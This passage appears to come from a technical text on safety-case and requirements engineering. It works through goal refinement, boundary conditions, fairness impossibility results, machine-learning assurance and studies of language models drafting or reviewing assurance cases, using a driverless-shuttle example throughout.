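A good refinement satisfies three conditions. It is complete if the sub-goals, together with the known facts about the domain, guarantee the goal. It is consistent if all the sub-goals can hold at once in that domain. It is minimal if the guarantee fails when any one of them is missing. With *Dom* for the domain facts, ⊨ for "guarantees" and ⊭ for "does not guarantee", this becomes:

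```
Complete:    {G1, ..., Gn, Dom} ⊨ G
Consistent:  {G1, ..., Gn, Dom} ⊭ false
Minimal:     for each i, {all sub-goals except Gi, Dom} ⊭ G
```

The four sub-goals are a minimal refinement because each one is necessary. Without the speed limit, for example, good brakes would not guarantee that the shuttle stops in time. If the company added a fifth sub-goal, that the shuttle sounds a horn, the refinement would no longer be minimal. The horn may be a good idea, but it is not necessary for the argument that the shuttle stops in time, and evidence about it would not strengthen that argument.

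Each agent must also be able to achieve its sub-goal. Suppose the company wants the shuttle to drive more slowly on wet roads. The controller cannot do this unless it can sense water. KAOS has standard patterns for replacing a condition that the machine cannot observe with one that it can. "The road is wet" becomes "the rain sensor is on", and K must then include the assumption that the sensor is on exactly when the road is wet. This assumption would be false on a street that a cleaning lorry has just sprayed.

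### Conditions that defeat a goal

KAOS analysts look for such failures systematically. An obstacle is a condition that defeats a goal. Formally, O is an obstacle to G if O and the domain facts together imply that G is false, and if O is compatible with those facts, so that it could really happen:

```
{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G
{O, Dom} ⊭ false
```

An analyst finds obstacles by assuming that the goal has failed and working backwards to what could have caused the failure. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend doing this for the lowest sub-goals, where the obstacles are specific enough for someone to judge how likely they are.

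They also define a list of obstacles as complete if the goal must hold when none of them occurs. In the textbook version of the Warsaw accident, the wheels of a moving aircraft might fail to turn because they are not lowered, because something blocks them, or because of aquaplaning. This list is complete only if engineers know that wheels always turn when none of the three obstacles is present, so completeness depends on what people know about the domain. A parked van, thick fog or a dirty lens could each hide a pedestrian from the shuttle, but nobody can prove that a person will always be visible from nine metres when all three are absent. In a safety case, the completeness of the list is a side-claim.

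Once engineers find an obstacle, they can try to prevent it, make it less likely or limit its effects. They can also weaken the goal or assign it to a different agent. For the handbrake, van Lamsweerde suggests either ignoring the motor's speed while the air conditioning is on or giving the driver a button. With the button, the controller no longer has to infer what the driver wants.

### Goals that a system meets to a degree

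A goal such as "the ride should be comfortable" does not fit this scheme, because no clear line separates a comfortable ride from an uncomfortable one. KAOS calls it a soft goal. Soft goals help engineers compare options. For example, a design with gentler braking scores better on comfort, but nobody can prove that it has achieved comfort.

Engineers can turn a soft goal, such as passenger comfort, into a hard one by setting a limit that a test can check, for instance that the shuttle never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared in normal running. But passengers may dispute the number, and the limit may be a poor measure of comfort, since a shuttle that jolts them a hundred times at 1.9 would pass.

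Safety goals do not fit neatly into either category. "The shuttle stops in time" is a hard goal for each encounter, whereas the regulator's limit of 0.5 injury crashes per million kilometres allows some failures but strictly caps their rate. Van Lamsweerde notes that deriving specifications and searching for obstacles both become much more complicated when a goal only has to hold in a certain percentage of cases, and that engineers have little support for working with such goals. This is a serious gap for safety cases because their main claims often take this form.

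The parties may also disagree about which goals are soft. The operator probably wants to keep delays low, but would accept a slightly longer journey for a large gain in safety. The timetable is a hard goal for someone who has to catch a train. The parents who want the shuttle to stay off the school street when children are leaving also have a hard goal, and shorter journeys elsewhere would not make up for breaking it.

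### A timetable that fails in the rain

The numbers in the shuttle's refinement determine its top speed. Before the brakes act, the shuttle travels for 0.5 seconds at its full speed *v*. It then needs a further *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *a* is the rate at which the brakes slow it. The two distances together must not exceed the 9 metres at which a person becomes visible:

```
0.5v + v²/(2a) ≤ 9
```

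On a dry road *a* is 5 metres per second squared, and the highest speed that satisfies the condition is 7.3 metres per second, or about 26 km/h. On a wet road *a* falls to 3, and the highest speed is exactly 6 metres per second, or 21.6 km/h. At that speed the shuttle covers 3 metres before the brakes act and 6 metres while they work.

Suppose the city also wants the shuttle to cover its 6 km route in 15 minutes of driving time, not counting stops, which requires an average of 24 km/h. The shuttle can keep to that timetable and still stop in time on a dry road, but not on a wet one. At 21.6 km/h, the trip takes 16 minutes and 40 seconds. At 24 km/h on a wet road, the shuttle needs 10.7 metres to stop, so it would still be moving at about 12 km/h when it reached a person who had stepped out 9 metres ahead.

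This kind of conflict is easy to miss. The two goals do not contradict each other, and the shuttle would meet both if the company ran all its trials in a dry summer. The people who wrote the goals may not have disagreed either, because they may never have thought about rain.

### Boundary conditions

Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, developed the theory of such conflicts. Goals diverge if they can all hold in general but become inconsistent under some particular circumstance, which is called a boundary condition. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, give the definition in three parts. BC is a boundary condition for the goals G1 to Gn if:

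```
1. {Dom, BC, G1, ..., Gn} ⊨ false
2. for each i, {Dom, BC, all goals except Gi} ⊭ false
3. BC is not simply the statement that the goals do not all hold
```

The first part requires that the goals cannot all hold when BC does. The second requires that dropping any one goal removes the contradiction, so every listed goal contributes to the conflict. The second part also rules out a BC that could never occur. The third rules out a BC that only restates that the goals conflict.

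"The whole route is wet during some trip" passes all three tests for the shuttle. On a fully wet route, the physics of braking makes the safety goal and the timetable incompatible. The shuttle could still meet either goal alone, by driving at 21 km/h for safety or 24 km/h for the timetable. The condition is also not a restatement of the two goals, because it is about the weather.

A more general boundary condition is that more than about 44% of the route is wet. Up to that point, the shuttle can make up time by driving at 26 km/h on the dry part, but beyond it the shuttle is either late or too fast to stop. This threshold helps an operator decide when to switch to a slower timetable, since switching for any rain would happen too often.

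Software can search for boundary conditions if someone first writes the goals in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "next". Degiovanni and colleagues use the example of a mine pump with two goals. The pump should be on when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and off when there is methane, because running it could set off an explosion. Both goals can be met as long as high water and methane never occur together. The researchers' program works out every way to satisfy the goals, then looks for situations outside that set. It finds more general conditions than earlier methods, which relied on fixed templates. However, *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (2021) warns that if a program finds too many boundary conditions, the repair stage takes a great deal of effort.

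### Repairing the conflict

Engineers can resolve the shuttle's conflict in several ways, and a different group pays for each.

| Repair | For the shuttle | Who mainly bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the timetable | Allow 17 minutes when the route is wet | Passengers in a hurry |
| Weaken the safety goal | Allow 24 km/h in the wet and accept some collisions at up to about 12 km/h | Pedestrians |
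| Avoid the boundary condition | Suspend the service when the route is wet | Passengers without a car |
| Change the street | Remove parking bays so that people are visible from 11 metres | Residents who park there |
| Change the machine | Start braking within 0.23 seconds, or fit tyres and brakes that achieve 4 metres per second squared in the wet | The company, and perhaps passengers who have to stand |

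The last two keep both goals but make the safety case depend on new facts, so the company would need evidence that the parking bays stay empty or that the new tyres grip as well when worn.

The operator might also question the safety goal. A human driver who takes a second to react would have to drive at about 18 km/h on a wet road to meet it, and the city's buses presumably go faster. Always stopping in time is a stricter standard than the comparison with a careful and competent driver, so the conflict may be a reason to ask what the parties meant by "safe".

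*ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) automates the repair stage. The program rewords the goals step by step until they are consistent with each other and no longer conflict under the known boundary conditions. It favors candidates close to the original, on the assumption that a competent engineer's first version was nearly right. It found several resolutions for each of 25 published specifications. Its genetic algorithms came close to 3 of the 8 repairs written by human experts.

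For the mine pump, the program produces the same two repairs earlier researchers proposed. One turns the pump on in high water only if there is no methane, and the other turns it off for methane only if the water is not high. The two are formally equally good, and closeness to the original wording is no basis for choosing between them, but the first lets the mine flood and the second runs a pump in explosive gas. A tool like this can usefully show the parties their options, but they have to negotiate the choice, as a later section discusses.

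### A conflict that no design removes

The shuttle company could escape its conflict by buying better tyres. Some conflicts allow no such escape, and the best-known example comes from fairness. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that alerts staff to patients who are likely to develop a dangerous condition. In one group of patients 30% develop it, and in another 10%. The hospital wants the system to treat the groups equally in three ways:

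- Equal precision. An alert is right equally often in both groups, here 50% of the time.
- Equal sensitivity. The system catches the same share of the patients who develop the condition, here 80%.
- Equal false-alarm rates. Patients who stay well are equally likely to receive an alert by mistake.

With 1,000 patients in each group, the first two demands settle the third:

| | Group with a 30% rate | Group with a 10% rate |
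|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop the condition | 300 | 100 |
| Caught by the system (80%) | 240 | 80 |
| False alarms (as many as correct alerts) | 240 | 80 |
| Patients who stay well | 700 | 900 |
| False-alarm rate | 34% | 9% |

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general formula in 2017. If *p* is the share of a group that develops the condition, then

```
false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity
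```

If precision and sensitivity are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false-alarm rates must differ too. The only exceptions are useless or perfect systems, such as one that never raises a false alarm.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in 2016 for systems that give each patient a risk score instead of a yes or no. They considered three demands. Scores should be calibrated, so that among patients with a score of 30% in either group, 30% develop the condition. Patients who develop it should have the same average score in both groups, and so should patients who stay well. Call these two averages *x* and *y*. Calibration implies that the average score in a group equals its rate *p*, which gives

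```
px + (1 − p)y = p
```

This equation has to hold for both groups with the same *x* and *y*. If their rates differ, the only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the system predicts every case correctly.

The boundary condition for this conflict is that the groups' base rates differ and the system makes mistakes. Both are normal in a hospital, so the hospital can't avoid the conflict by waiting for conditions to change, as one might wait for dry weather. It has to give up one of the three demands. Equalising the false-alarm rates can be unattractive because it makes the system worse for one of the groups. To bring the first group's false-alarm rate down to 9% while keeping precision at 50%, the hospital could suppress about three in four of that group's alerts at random, but the system would then catch only 21% of the group's cases instead of 80%. Or it could add false alarms in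 the second group until that group's rate reached 34%, but then only about one in five of the group's alerts would be right.

The theorems came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. According to *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024), the news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was discriminatory because it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants as low-risk more often than black defendants. Critics replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Both sides' figures can be correct when the recorded rates of reoffending differ between the two groups.

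People can still dispute the rates, which belong to K. If doctors miss the condition more often in the second group, that group's true rate may be higher than 10%. Better diagnosis would then narrow the gap between the two groups' rates, and it would remove the conflict if the true rates were equal.

Kaas and colleagues consider purely statistical approaches to fairness deficient, and they want developers to justify their choice of fairness measure in the assurance case, as well as the result. The company behind COMPAS did not publish its reasons for satisfying some measures rather than others. Given the theorems, developers who claim in an assurance case that a system is "fair" based on one measure should at least name the measures the system fails.

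### When examples replace the specification

So far the specification S has been something an engineer can write down, such as "apply the brakes when the sensors register an object". But the shuttle's camera system has to recognise people, and nobody can write a rule for which patterns of pixels are a person. Its developers instead collect labelled images and train a neural network on them. Current safety certification requires a correct and complete specification before a system goes into operation (Rueß and Burton, 2022, *Safe AI*), but a learned component that works on an open street does not have one.

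They use "semantic gap" to mean the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification covers. One cause is an environment too varied to describe in full. Another is that machines are taking over decisions that used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement. For example, a bus driver decides how much room to give teenagers pushing each other on the kerb, and no transport authority ever needed to write a rule for it. Rueß and Burton think that such gaps also make it harder to define acceptance criteria.

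Disputed requirements can go unnoticed at this point. An annotator who labels a child on a scooter as a cyclist, or leaves out a person half hidden by a van, affects what the shuttle will brake for. The parties who argued over the wording of the top-level claim may never learn of that decision.

Engineers can still say how well a learned component must perform, even if they cannot say how it should do so. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Engineers using it start with the safety requirements of the whole system, identify the part that falls to the learned component, and translate that part into performance and robustness requirements. Performance requirements state how accurate the component's output must be, and robustness requirements state the range of conditions in which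 it must stay that accurate.

Half a second passes before the shuttle's brakes act. If the brakes need 0.2 seconds of that to respond, 0.3 seconds are left for recognising a person. A camera that takes ten images a second supplies three images in that time. The company might then require the network to recognise a person at 9 metres in at least one of three successive images in 99.9% of encounters.

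A shuttle could meet a requirement on single images and still fall far short of 99.9% in the street, because a network's misses are not independent. If they were, a network that misses a person in 10% of images would miss the same person three times in a row in only 0.1% of encounters. But a network that fails to recognise a child in a Halloween costume in the first image will probably fail in the next two as well.

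The company also needs a limit on false detections, because a shuttle that brakes for shadows will throw its passengers around. Making the network quicker to report a person usually increases false detections, so the conflict between pedestrians' safety and passengers' safety also arises within this one component.

The robustness requirements would list rain, low sun and darkness, along with differences among pedestrians. The list matters because a high average can hide poor performance on a small group. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians on the route, the network could recognise only 60% of them and still reach 99% overall. Someone has to decide which groups get their own threshold, and that decision can be as contentious as the overall threshold.

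AMLAS then derives requirements for the data, which should be complete, accurate, balanced and relevant to the place where the system will operate. For a learned component, part of K is therefore an assumption that the images used for training and testing resemble the city's streets. The step from K and S to R also changes from a logical proof to a statistical inference, which can be wrong even when every premise is true.

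Developers of general-purpose models often publish results without stating the requirements behind them. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the requirements from OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. Two annotators, with a third expert to settle differences, identified 74 claims about the model and traced them to 22 implicit requirements. They often had to supply their own definitions of terms such as "violent attack".

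Many of the requirements would be hard to use in a safety case. At least six compare GPT-5 with earlier models, for example by requiring that it hallucinate less, and a model could meet those and still be far from acceptable. Another amounts to a promise of further research into users' emotional dependency, and no test of the model could confirm that the promise was kept. The evidence is also uneven, with 29 of the 74 claims supporting a single requirement on biological and chemical capabilities.

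Inferring requirements from claims is also unreliable. One item on the researchers' list is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", although OpenAI's framework treats self-improvement as a danger to watch for. OpenAI would probably not recognise this as its own goal, and an outside reader has no stated requirement to check it against. Another item, "GPT-5 shall be fair", is supported by only one claim in the card and does not specify a measure of fairness.

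## How much of the argument follows from the requirements

The company can calculate the shuttle's top speed on a wet road from its stopping requirement, once someone has measured the visibility and the braking. If the rest of the safety case followed from the requirements in the same way, the company could generate it with a program and send it to the regulator.

Part of a safety case follows by rule from a set of stated requirements if everyone who applies the same procedure to those requirements gets the same result. Producing a claim is easier than showing that it is true, since a program can write "the hazard log is complete" without anyone having looked for missing hazards.

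### Goal trees and GSN

The case for derivation starts from the similarity between KAOS goal trees and GSN trees. An engineer can convert the first into the second by turning each goal into a GSN goal, each refinement into a strategy and each domain assumption into an assumption box. Known obstacles become defeaters. For the shuttle on a dry road, this gives:

```
Goal: The shuttle stops before reaching anyone who steps
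      into its path
  Strategy: argue over visibility, delay, braking and speed

    Assumption: People who step out are visible from 9 m
      Defeater: a parked van hides them
      Evidence: ?
    Goal: The brakes begin to act within 0.5 s
      Evidence: ?
    Goal: The brakes slow the shuttle by at least 5 m/s
          every second
      Evidence: ?
    Goal: The shuttle never drives faster than 26 km/h
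      Evidence: ?
```

Converting the requirements into claims is mechanical but useful, because a reviewer can trace each claim back to a requirement and see where evidence is missing. However, it does not resolve the questions that were already open.

*PLACIDUS* (2024), a method for building assurance cases for families of similar products, treats GSN strategies in the same way. The parent goal should hold if all the sub-goals are true, and a case counts as "deductive" if every strategy meets this condition. In its example, engineers have tested a system with a model checker, a program that searches a model of the system for violations of a property. The main claim has four sub-claims: the model represents the system, the formula expresses the intended property, the search found no violations, and the checking procedure is sound. The search result directly supports only the claim that there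 were no violations, and the example includes no support for the claim that the model represents the system.

### Cases generated from proofs and designs

Formal proofs allow more automation. *Deriving Safety Cases from Machine-Generated Proofs* (Basir, Denney and Fischer, 2009) builds safety cases from proofs found by theorem-proving programs. The theorem becomes the top goal, and each inference rule becomes a strategy. For example, a standard way to prove "if A, then B" is to assume A and prove B from it. For the specification "if the sensors register an object, the controller applies the brakes", the safety case assumes that the sensors have registered an object, and its sub-goal is to show that the controller applies the brakes. Basir and colleagues leave out the prover's bookkeeping so that people can follow the argument without understanding the formal details.

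*Deriving Safety Cases from Automatically Constructed Proofs* warns that formal proofs can mislead because they are often hard to understand and may depend on assumptions nobody has justified. This is part of the reason for giving a safety case the same structure as the proof, which makes those assumptions visible. The structure doesn't add any support for the conclusion, and an earlier paper by the same researchers on safety cases for automatically generated code (2008) acknowledges that the evidence still comes from the proofs.

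*Automating the Assembly of Aviation Safety Cases* describes a trial on the Swift, an unmanned aircraft that NASA was developing. A formal method applied to the software automatically produced one part of the argument. People wrote the part about the whole aircraft using the results of a safety analysis, and a program then joined the two.

An argument can also start from the design. *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design* (Hawkins, Habli and colleagues, 2015) connects an assurance case to models of the design and the engineering process through a "weaving model", which records how their parts correspond. An engineer might write the pattern "measure M controls hazard H", and a program could then fill in M and H from the other models. *Developing Assurance Cases for D-MILS Systems* (Hawkins, Kelly and Habli) uses automatically completed patterns for a small cryptographic controller.

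This kind of automation is probably most valuable when something changes. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2022) note that a changed design or an added hazard forces engineers to re-evaluate old claims or write new ones. A program can find the affected claims quickly, but only by following links that someone has recorded. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Need for a Weaving Model in Assurance Case Automation*, therefore require engineers to capture the dependencies between models explicitly, completely and correctly, which is a demanding task on a large system.

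### Outer and inner arguments

In work on security requirements published in 2008, Charles Haley and colleagues clearly separated derivation from judgement. The outer argument of their "satisfaction arguments" is a formal proof that the system meets its requirement, given premises about how the system and the people around it behave. The inner arguments are informal, in the style of Toulmin, and give reasons to believe those premises.

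One of their examples is a personnel system that must show employees' data only to human resources staff. The outer argument is roughly that the system shows data only to people with valid credentials, and only human resources staff have valid credentials, so only they see the data. An inner argument then has to support the premise about who has credentials. Possible rebuttals are that a member of staff is dishonest, is tricked into giving away a password, or keeps the credentials after moving to another department.

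The outer argument takes only a few lines, and nobody would dispute it. Almost all the difficulty is in the inner arguments, which do not follow from the requirement.

### Ten requirements for the argument itself

Loba and colleagues derive a safety argument for automated vehicles from ten requirements on the argument itself, whereas the requirements discussed so far apply to the system. They took eight of the ten from the literature and added two based on their experience with stakeholders.

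| Origin | What the argument has to include |
|---|---|
| Literature, on the overall structure | A risk argument; a division of it into a product argument and a process argument; confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust the risk argument; an argument about compliance with the law; an argument about conformance to standards |
| Literature, on the contents | How the developer manages each hazard; the system's whole life, including operation; the organisation and its safety culture |
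| Stakeholders' concerns | Context that lets outsiders understand the argument; a "soundness argument" about how its writers dealt with uncertainty |

The product argument is about whether the vehicle can drive without unreasonable risk, and the process argument is about whether the organisation can develop such a vehicle. Loba and colleagues arranged these parts into a generic structure, based on work for a project on automated lorries that drive between logistics centres.

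The ten requirements allow more than one argument structure. Loba and colleagues place the arguments about laws and standards under the process argument, while the literature they cite keeps them separate. Both arrangements seem to satisfy all ten requirements. Loba and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of an argument is always subjective.

A company that adopts the structure also has to make many decisions to fill it in. There is no agreed list of standards that apply to automated vehicles, so the company must justify the ones it selects. It must also translate legal texts, which are often open to interpretation, into engineering requirements. The structure still protects well against forgetting a whole topic, such as what happens after the vehicle enters service.

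### Five things that derivation cannot provide

Even if a program converts the shuttle's requirements into a flawless argument tree, the company still needs true domain assumptions, a complete list of hazards, sufficient evidence, a justified threshold, and correct requirements.

The program copies the nine-metre figure from the goal model. If delivery vans start parking on the route and people become visible only at six metres, the tree stays the same and every step in it remains valid. But a shuttle driving at 26 km/h on a dry road would still be moving at about 19 km/h when it reached someone who had stepped out six metres ahead. The company can discover the shorter distance only by measuring it on the route.

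The list of hazards also comes from outside the derivation. In the insulin pump case that Hawkins describes, arguing over each hazard gives the three sub-claims almost automatically once the hazard log exists, but the argument omits any hazard missing from the log. Safety measures can also add hazards. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a fire suppression system for an electronics bay, which can itself fail in dangerous ways. Engineers therefore have to repeat the hazard analysis until the results stop changing.

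Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures behind such accidents to requirements validation, the process of checking that the requirements deal with all the hazards. Their main example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. The claim is sweeping, but if it is even roughly right, deriving arguments from requirements automates work that is already done well.

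*A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) notes that conventional GSN gives no reason to think that the evidence or sub-goals are sufficient. The requirement that the shuttle's network recognise people in 99.9% of encounters specifies what the company must measure, but not how many encounters to test or whether trials in June are informative about a dark afternoon in December.

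Disputes between the parties affect the threshold most directly. From the regulator's limit of 0.5 injury crashes per million kilometres and the operator's limit of 1.0, a program can generate two trees that differ only in the number at the top. A tree based on the pedestrians' association's limit would have no branch about passengers. All three arguments could be valid, and nothing in the derivation favours any of them. Bloomfield and Rushby call the tolerability of risk a social and political issue, which involves asking who bears the risk and who benefits. They observe that people seem to tolerate deaths in cars more than deaths in aircraft or trains.

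Finally, the requirement itself may be wrong or incomplete. A shuttle that never leaves its depot would meet the requirement to stop before reaching anyone who steps into its path, and its safety case would be short and convincing, but passengers would be right to object that it doesn't take them anywhere. The parents' demand about the school street also can't be derived from the stopping requirement.

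A company can respond to any of these gaps by writing another requirement, for instance that an independent team must review the hazard log. A program can then add the claim that the team reviewed it. Someone still has to judge whether the review was good enough, and a further requirement about the quality of reviews would raise the same question.

### Keeping the steps deductive

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that judgement is necessary, and their method, Assurance 2.0, is meant to confine it to places where a reader can find it. The method builds on CAE and allows only five kinds of step. Engineers can make a vague claim precise, substitute one claim for another, decompose a claim, calculate a value from other values, or bring in evidence. Each step should normally be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if its sub-claims and side-claim are true. Engineers have to mark any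 other step as inductive and examine it with special care.

In the shuttle's first tree, a deductive step to the top-level claim requires the side-claim that collisions, hard braking and doors are the only hazards. It also requires the three risks to be acceptable together, not only separately.

Assurance 2.0 treats evidence similarly, separating a "measured claim", which describes only what the evidence is, from a "useful claim", which interprets it. For example, the measured claim might be that the shuttle stopped for every dummy on the track, and the useful claim that it stops for people on the route. The step between them typically relies on a theory, in this case about how closely dummies resemble pedestrians.

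Bloomfield and Rushby want standards bodies to publish such theories, along with reusable arguments, instead of guidelines. Engineers could then assemble much of a safety case from a library, partly with software. This would be more promising than deriving the case from the requirements alone, because the library would contain knowledge that the requirements lack. But the theories have to be developed first, and Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluation doesn't yet have the ones it needs.

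They also prefer arguments that the design rules out a danger to arguments that the danger is improbable. Suppose someone worries that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. Telling them that the core does not contain enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion is much more convincing than telling them that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the fuel into the necessary arrangement.

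Putting the argument in deductive form may not make it more certain. The claim that a hazard log is complete is as uncertain as the inductive step it replaces, so the uncertainty has only moved. For a vehicle on an open street, the argument as a whole still seems inductive, however engineers draw the tree. Moving the uncertainty is still worthwhile because reviewers can challenge a written side-claim more easily than an unstated assumption. But readers who see valid steps everywhere may trust the conclusion more than the side-claims justify.

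Bloomfield and Rushby also set a very demanding standard for accepting an argument. It must be "indefeasible", meaning that nobody can think of new information that would change the judgement. Whether an argument meets this standard depends on what the people judging it can imagine. Engineers who had never thought about Halloween costumes might sincerely believe that nothing could change their minds about the shuttle's cameras. Whoever writes the case must refute every defeater or accept it as a residual risk, and the parties can disagree about which residual risks are acceptable.

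Machine learning makes the standard even harder to meet. Assurance 2.0 allows claims about probabilities, such as a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, so a deductive step can use a statistical result to support a higher-level claim. But the evidence has to support the claimed probability. For foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products build on, Bloomfield and Rushby think current methods such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) give very low confidence.

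They suggest surrounding such models with "guards", simpler components that check the model's behaviour while it runs. For the shuttle, a guard could be an emergency brake that responds to any solid object ahead, whether or not the network has recognised a person. Engineers could then make a stronger argument because they had changed the system. Guards are probably the most practical part of the proposal, but they work only when someone can write down what to check, and there is no agreed rule for checking whether a chatbot's answer is fair.

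### Working backwards from the GPT-5 system card

Khuu and colleagues had to work backwards from the 74 claims in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card to 22 implicit requirements. They defined a claim as any statement about what the system could or couldn't do, or about a threat that OpenAI had mitigated. Two annotators, one specialising in AI safety and the other in machine learning practice, met with an expert in requirements and safety-critical systems for about ten hours over three weeks to agree on the claims. The annotators then drafted requirements from the claims, and all three met again to merge similar ones and clarify the wording.

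The results depended on how the annotators interpreted words. For instance, they had to decide whether a test for social bias was also evidence about deception. The card defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. The annotators concluded that a biased answer need not be deceptive, so they did not connect that test to the requirement on deception. A team with a broader definition would have connected the two.

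The requirement with 29 supporting claims is that GPT-5 have little or no chemical or biological capability. Khuu and colleagues diagrammed the argument for it and found that half of the evidence was about safeguards. Besides safeguards, the biological branch had three lines of argument about how much the model could help people with dangerous work, while the chemical branch had only one threshold assessment. The card discusses the two kinds of capability together, so a reader of the prose could easily miss how much weaker the chemical argument is.

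The diagram for "GPT-5 shall be fair" has three boxes: the requirement, the strategy of testing for bias, and the results of a single benchmark. A program could have generated these boxes from the requirement and the benchmark's name. The argument is structurally complete, because the evidence supports the strategy and the strategy supports the requirement, even though the card never defines fairness. The benchmark, BBQ, is a hand-built set of questions that test for social bias. Khuu and colleagues cite research showing that it needed additional questions to capture social biases specific to Korea.

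The study covers one OpenAI card, and nobody at the company has confirmed the 22 requirements. Khuu and colleagues recommend interviewing the people who write such cards, and report that their earlier work on cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave consistent results. Counting claims is a crude way to measure support, since one good experiment may support a requirement better than 29 weak claims do. Some apparent gaps may arise because OpenAI defines several requirements in its Preparedness Framework, a separate document.

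### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models do not need a formal specification, so they can draft parts of a safety case that proof-based tools cannot. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires manufacturers of digital products to document how they meet a set of security requirements. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on PATROLIoT, a system of sensors and cameras that watches for wildfires. They gave the agent a requirement from the act and a short description of the product. The agent then searched the company's documents, refined its searches based on what it found, and wrote a tree of claims, arguments and evidence.

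The agent wrote 70 assurance cases from seven requirements. The cases contained 356 pieces of evidence, of which 307 (86%) cited a document or other artefact. This percentage measures traceability and, as Ikhwantri and colleagues point out, doesn't show that the evidence is correct or the case valid. The 49 pieces without a citation may help the company find missing documentation.

The team also trained a smaller model to check whether one statement in a case supports another. The best version was right 88% of the time on material from an independent auditor, but the test contained only 24 pairs of statements. The product owner, who is also a co-author, then reviewed a small sample of that version's judgements and agreed with only 42% of them. With so little data, neither figure reliably predicts how well the checker would work on another product.

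In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had language models review assurance cases written by people. They gave four cases to four models, using four review criteria, three prompt styles and five repetitions, which produced 960 reviews. The models found some real faults. For example, DeepSeek-R1 flagged an unsupported claim in a case for a painkiller pump that "overinfusion" had been mitigated. All four models also sometimes made things up, such as parts of a case that did not exist.

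The models' average ratings were similar, mostly around 3 on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect), but their individual ratings hardly agreed. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found values from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most ratings fall within a narrow range, so the models may have disagreed less than these values suggest. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are much more capable and would probably make fewer mistakes.

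*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) raises doubts that better models might not remove. The two NASA researchers found 14 works on the subject, eight of which tested whether the idea worked. Some of the tests checked whether a model could answer questions about GSN, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. In one test, a model completely identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider.

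Graydon and Lehman do not find such results convincing. The examples were older than the models' training data, so the models might have been repeating what they had seen. They were also small and academic, and left out much of what a real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman concluded that no study had shown the tools to be effective and that they were still "experimental". Part of this criticism does not apply to the wildfire experiment, since the agent worked from a company's confidential documents and could hardly have memorised the answers. But the experiment did not test whether the resulting arguments were sound, so Graydon and Lehman's conclusion still seems right.

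Graydon and Lehman's main concern is that automation could make the thinking behind a safety argument, which is the hard part of writing one, more difficult for engineers to do well and more tempting to skip. Supervising a model's draft is a different task from writing one, and they say that nobody knows how well people do it. They also want a fairer comparison between language models and engineers who have a checklist of common defeaters, because those engineers might do as well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, raise the related possibility that people produce good cases because they struggle.

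Reviewers may not know which parts of a safety case a person has thought hard about. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that cases written by language models could be difficult to distinguish from those written by people. This matters especially when the requirement is disputed, because a model that writes the shuttle's safety case has to put some definition of "acceptably safe" in the context box. If it used the operator's limit, the rest of the argument could still follow, and the regulator might read many pages of sound reasoning before noticing that its own limit was missing.

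## Splitting a claim into sub-claims and checking that nothing is lost

A program can turn the shuttle's hazard log into a row of sub-claims, but only after someone has decided to divide the company's claim by hazard. The company could instead divide it by the parts of the vehicle or the stages of the vehicle's life. The choice affects what reviewers notice. The pedestrians' association can go straight to the goal about striking pedestrians if the tree is organised by hazard, but in a tree organised by component it would have to piece that risk together from branches about cameras, brakes and software.

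Each way of dividing the claim also needs a different side-claim to show that nothing is missing.

### Five ways to divide a claim

| Split by | What readers see easily | What readers can miss | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Which harms the company considered and what it did about each | Hazards outside the log, and risks that are tolerable singly but too high together | The log is complete and the total risk is acceptable |
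| Component | Who has to show what | Accidents in which every part works as specified | Parts that meet their specifications are also safe together |
| Life-cycle stage | Early design decisions and plans for after launch | Problems at the handover between stages | The stages cover the whole life, and later stages respect the assumptions of earlier ones |
| Route to harm | How an accident would unfold and where someone could stop it | Routes nobody imagined | The listed routes represent all the serious ones |
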